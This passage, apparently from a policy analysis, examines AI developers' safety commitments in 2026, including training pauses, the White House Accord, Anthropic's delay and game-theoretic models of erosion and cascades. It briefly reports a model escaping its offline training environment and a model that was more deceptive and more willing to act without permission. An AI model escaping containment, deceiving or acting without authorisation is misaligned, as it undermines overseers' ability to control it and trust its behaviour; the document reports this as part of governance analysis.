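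OpenAI soon made more expensive decisions. It paused frontier training on 20 September, after a model escaped the offline copy of the web it was training in, and resumed on 1 October (ETV Bharat, *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents*, 2026). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to act without permission.

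The commentator thezvi suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new large model until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. According to the same commentary, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. OpenAI had promised in September to build voluntary standards with other labs, with or without government support.

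The White House Accord brought in a wider group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. President Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the Accord as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

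Each signatory agreed to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

### Anthropic's delay and the proposed limits

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Amodei, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A training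 delay of at least six weeks could therefore be substantial, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

Outsiders have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this sceptical author believes Anthropic postponed something. The length and purpose of the delay are less certain. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time.

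Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate. In Häggström's example, six more generations of models come before AI reaches a much higher level, so the waits add up to only twelve weeks.

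Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented these steps as first moves towards a law that would include speed limits and mandatory testing. A few hours later, OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. It suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Kaplan responded on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving the company's own figures but arguing that developers could easily game the measure. By then the two companies were discussing how to define a limit, but neither had agreed to stop at one.

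These decisions may have had reasons other than safety. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which may have made it easier to pause training. Anthropic made its announcement eleven days after its shares began trading, and the share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, though, so the rise is poor evidence that investors welcome delay.

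### Where the law sets a floor

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine is about 0.001 per cent of what Anthropic raised from its share offering. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk.

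Some companies now have separate documents for their legal duties and their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its older voluntary framework can go further and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A developer could therefore weaken its voluntary policy and still meet the legal minimum. Promises to pause are in the voluntary policies, which are easier to change.

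Governments can also intervene directly. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, citing national security under export-control rules. But developers can't rely on such an order the way they could on a fixed standard.

### Erosion, cascade, common cause or coordination?

Slow erosion best describes the written promises up to the middle of 2026. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause sixteen months after widening its competitor clause, a gap of more than half its framework's life, whereas the distillers' television ban collapsed in less than 2 per cent of its lifetime. But OpenAI would probably not have accepted repeated delays a few months later if rising costs had been steadily eroding conduct too. Anthropic's written promises and its conduct moved in opposite directions in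 February, when it was already holding back Mythos.

The gradual model also predicts hysteresis, meaning that developers would not restore their commitments just because competition eased to its earlier level. No leading developer seems to have restored an unconditional promise to pause, which is consistent with this. But competition has not eased to its 2023 level, so the prediction has not been tested.

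A cascade is harder to find. If rivals had exit thresholds of 1 and treated Anthropic's change as an exit, some should have followed within weeks. None did, which could be because their thresholds were higher or because Anthropic had changed the wording of its commitments but not its safeguards. So far, developers have also been slower to copy delays than easy promises, although Anthropic had hoped to start a race to the top. Altman copied the promise of evaluators within a day, but Anthropic first disclosed its training delay 69 days after OpenAI announced its August pause.

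A common cause is the best explanation for the shift towards caution. Four developers disclosed similar incidents within two months, and OpenAI was already discussing a slowdown before Amodei published. OpenAI had the most serious breach and a model it might have to rate Critical, and it was the first to slow down. But if a common cause were the whole explanation, the companies should have reacted more similarly. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed their own incidents by early August, yet neither slowed down that month. Their incidents may have been less alarming, but an analyst who adjusts the severity of each incident after seeing how the company reacted can make this explanation fit almost anything.

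The matching promises of September look more like renewed coordination, as in an assurance game. But that game also predicts that companies will start holding back together once they trust one another's intentions. Instead, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The planned standards body and the Accord may build that trust, but most decisions that required a sacrifice have so far been unilateral.

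The more specialised models have also missed something:

- In a global game, a public announcement can move everyone's expectations at once. Anthropic's deletion was as public as possible, but no abrupt wave of exits followed. The cost of keeping promises may have been well below the switching point, but nobody measured it.
- With trigger strategies, firms should retaliate against a defector and show less restraint when they expect the race to end soon. No rival visibly retaliated, and the prospect of self-improving AI led to more calls for restraint.
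- Green and Porter's model predicts that ambiguous signs of cheating will sometimes set off a breakdown. Developers had many reasons to doubt one another's safeguards in 2026, but no breakdown followed.
- In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes firms more willing to keep pace with safety research, which fits the change in tone. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

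On this evidence, the written commitments eroded, and then a shared scare made some developers more careful in practice. There has been no collapse in the sense used here.

### How little a dozen firms can establish

Suppose Anthropic's February change counts as an exit and nobody followed it. In the earlier example of a cascade among eight developers with random thresholds, the chance that nobody would follow a first exit was 39 per cent. If developers ignored one another, the chance of no further exits within a few months might be 90 per cent. Starting from even odds between the two explanations, the probability of the cascade explanation falls from 50 per cent to 0.39/(0.39 + 0.90), or about 30 per cent, which makes it less likely but does not rule it out.

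Looking at each rival separately doesn't help much. Eleven other companies had frameworks at the time. Even if all eleven decided independently and none followed, the usual 5 per cent test could not rule out a 24 per cent chance that any given company would follow an exit like Anthropic's. For Anthropic's three closest rivals alone, the figure is 63 per cent.

The companies also don't decide independently. They hire from the same small pool of researchers and face the same governments. The Hugging Face breach influenced OpenAI's August pause and Amodei's essay, and helped create the pressure behind the Accord. Statistically, these may be closer to one event than to several, even if a table lists them separately.

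The evidence about developers' conduct is the weakest, because most of it comes from the companies themselves. They have more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that they shortened a test, which would make the industry look more careful than it is.

### A modest modelling exercise

A fair test would compare several simple models and fix their predictions before the outcomes are known. Let h be the chance that a company weakens a given promise in a given month:

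h = a + sS + bk.

Here a is the chance that the developer would weaken the promise anyway. S is 1 after an outside shock and 0 otherwise, and s is the shock's effect. The number of rivals that have visibly weakened the promise in the past three months is k, and b is the effect of each. A model of independent erosion uses only a, a common-cause model uses a and s, a cascade model uses a and b, and a mixed model uses all three. A model of renewed coordination would subtract an amount for each rival that had recently strengthened its commitment.

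Nobody knows these values, so the analyst would use ranges. Suppose a is between 1 and 5 per cent, and s and b are each between 10 and 30 percentage points. The table shows the chance that at least one of five companies weakens its promise in the next month.

| Model | After an outside shock, with no exits | After one rival's exit, with no shock |
|---|---|---|
| Independent erosion | 5–23% | 5–23% |
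| Common cause | 44–88% | 5–23% |
| Cascade | 5–23% | 44–88% |
| Mixed | 44–88% | 44–88% |

The ranges are guesses, but they show which events would be informative. A month with an exit but no shock could distinguish a common cause from a cascade, while a month with both would barely help.

Even then, one event would not settle which model is right. If a is 5 per cent and b is 20 points, the chance that at least one of the five follows an exit is 76 per cent under the cascade model and 23 per cent under the independent model. If the two models were considered equally likely beforehand, an exit that someone followed would raise the probability of the cascade model to 77 per cent, and one that nobody followed would lower it to 23 per cent.

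The analyst could score each forecast by squaring the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If someone followed, the cascade model would score about 0.06 and the independent model about 0.59. Over many events, this method would penalise models whose confident forecasts were wrong.

The hardest step is deciding what counts as weakening. Anthropic's February change is an exit if the promise was to pause, but not if it was to maintain existing safeguards. Two people should classify each change independently, record changes in text separately from changes in conduct, and publish their rules before the next event. They should also run the models under both classifications, since a result that depends on one disputed label would be weak.

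The Accord's deadlines are convenient dates for a first set of forecasts, but hiring an auditor costs so little that every model would predict near-perfect compliance. Anthropic's January training date would be a better test. The company has promised to extend the delay if its safety work is not ready, and it would lose more by waiting if a rival released a strong model in the meantime. The forecasters could record the probability of an extension now, both with and without such a release, and later ask the evaluators inside Anthropic whether the safety work was finished when training began.
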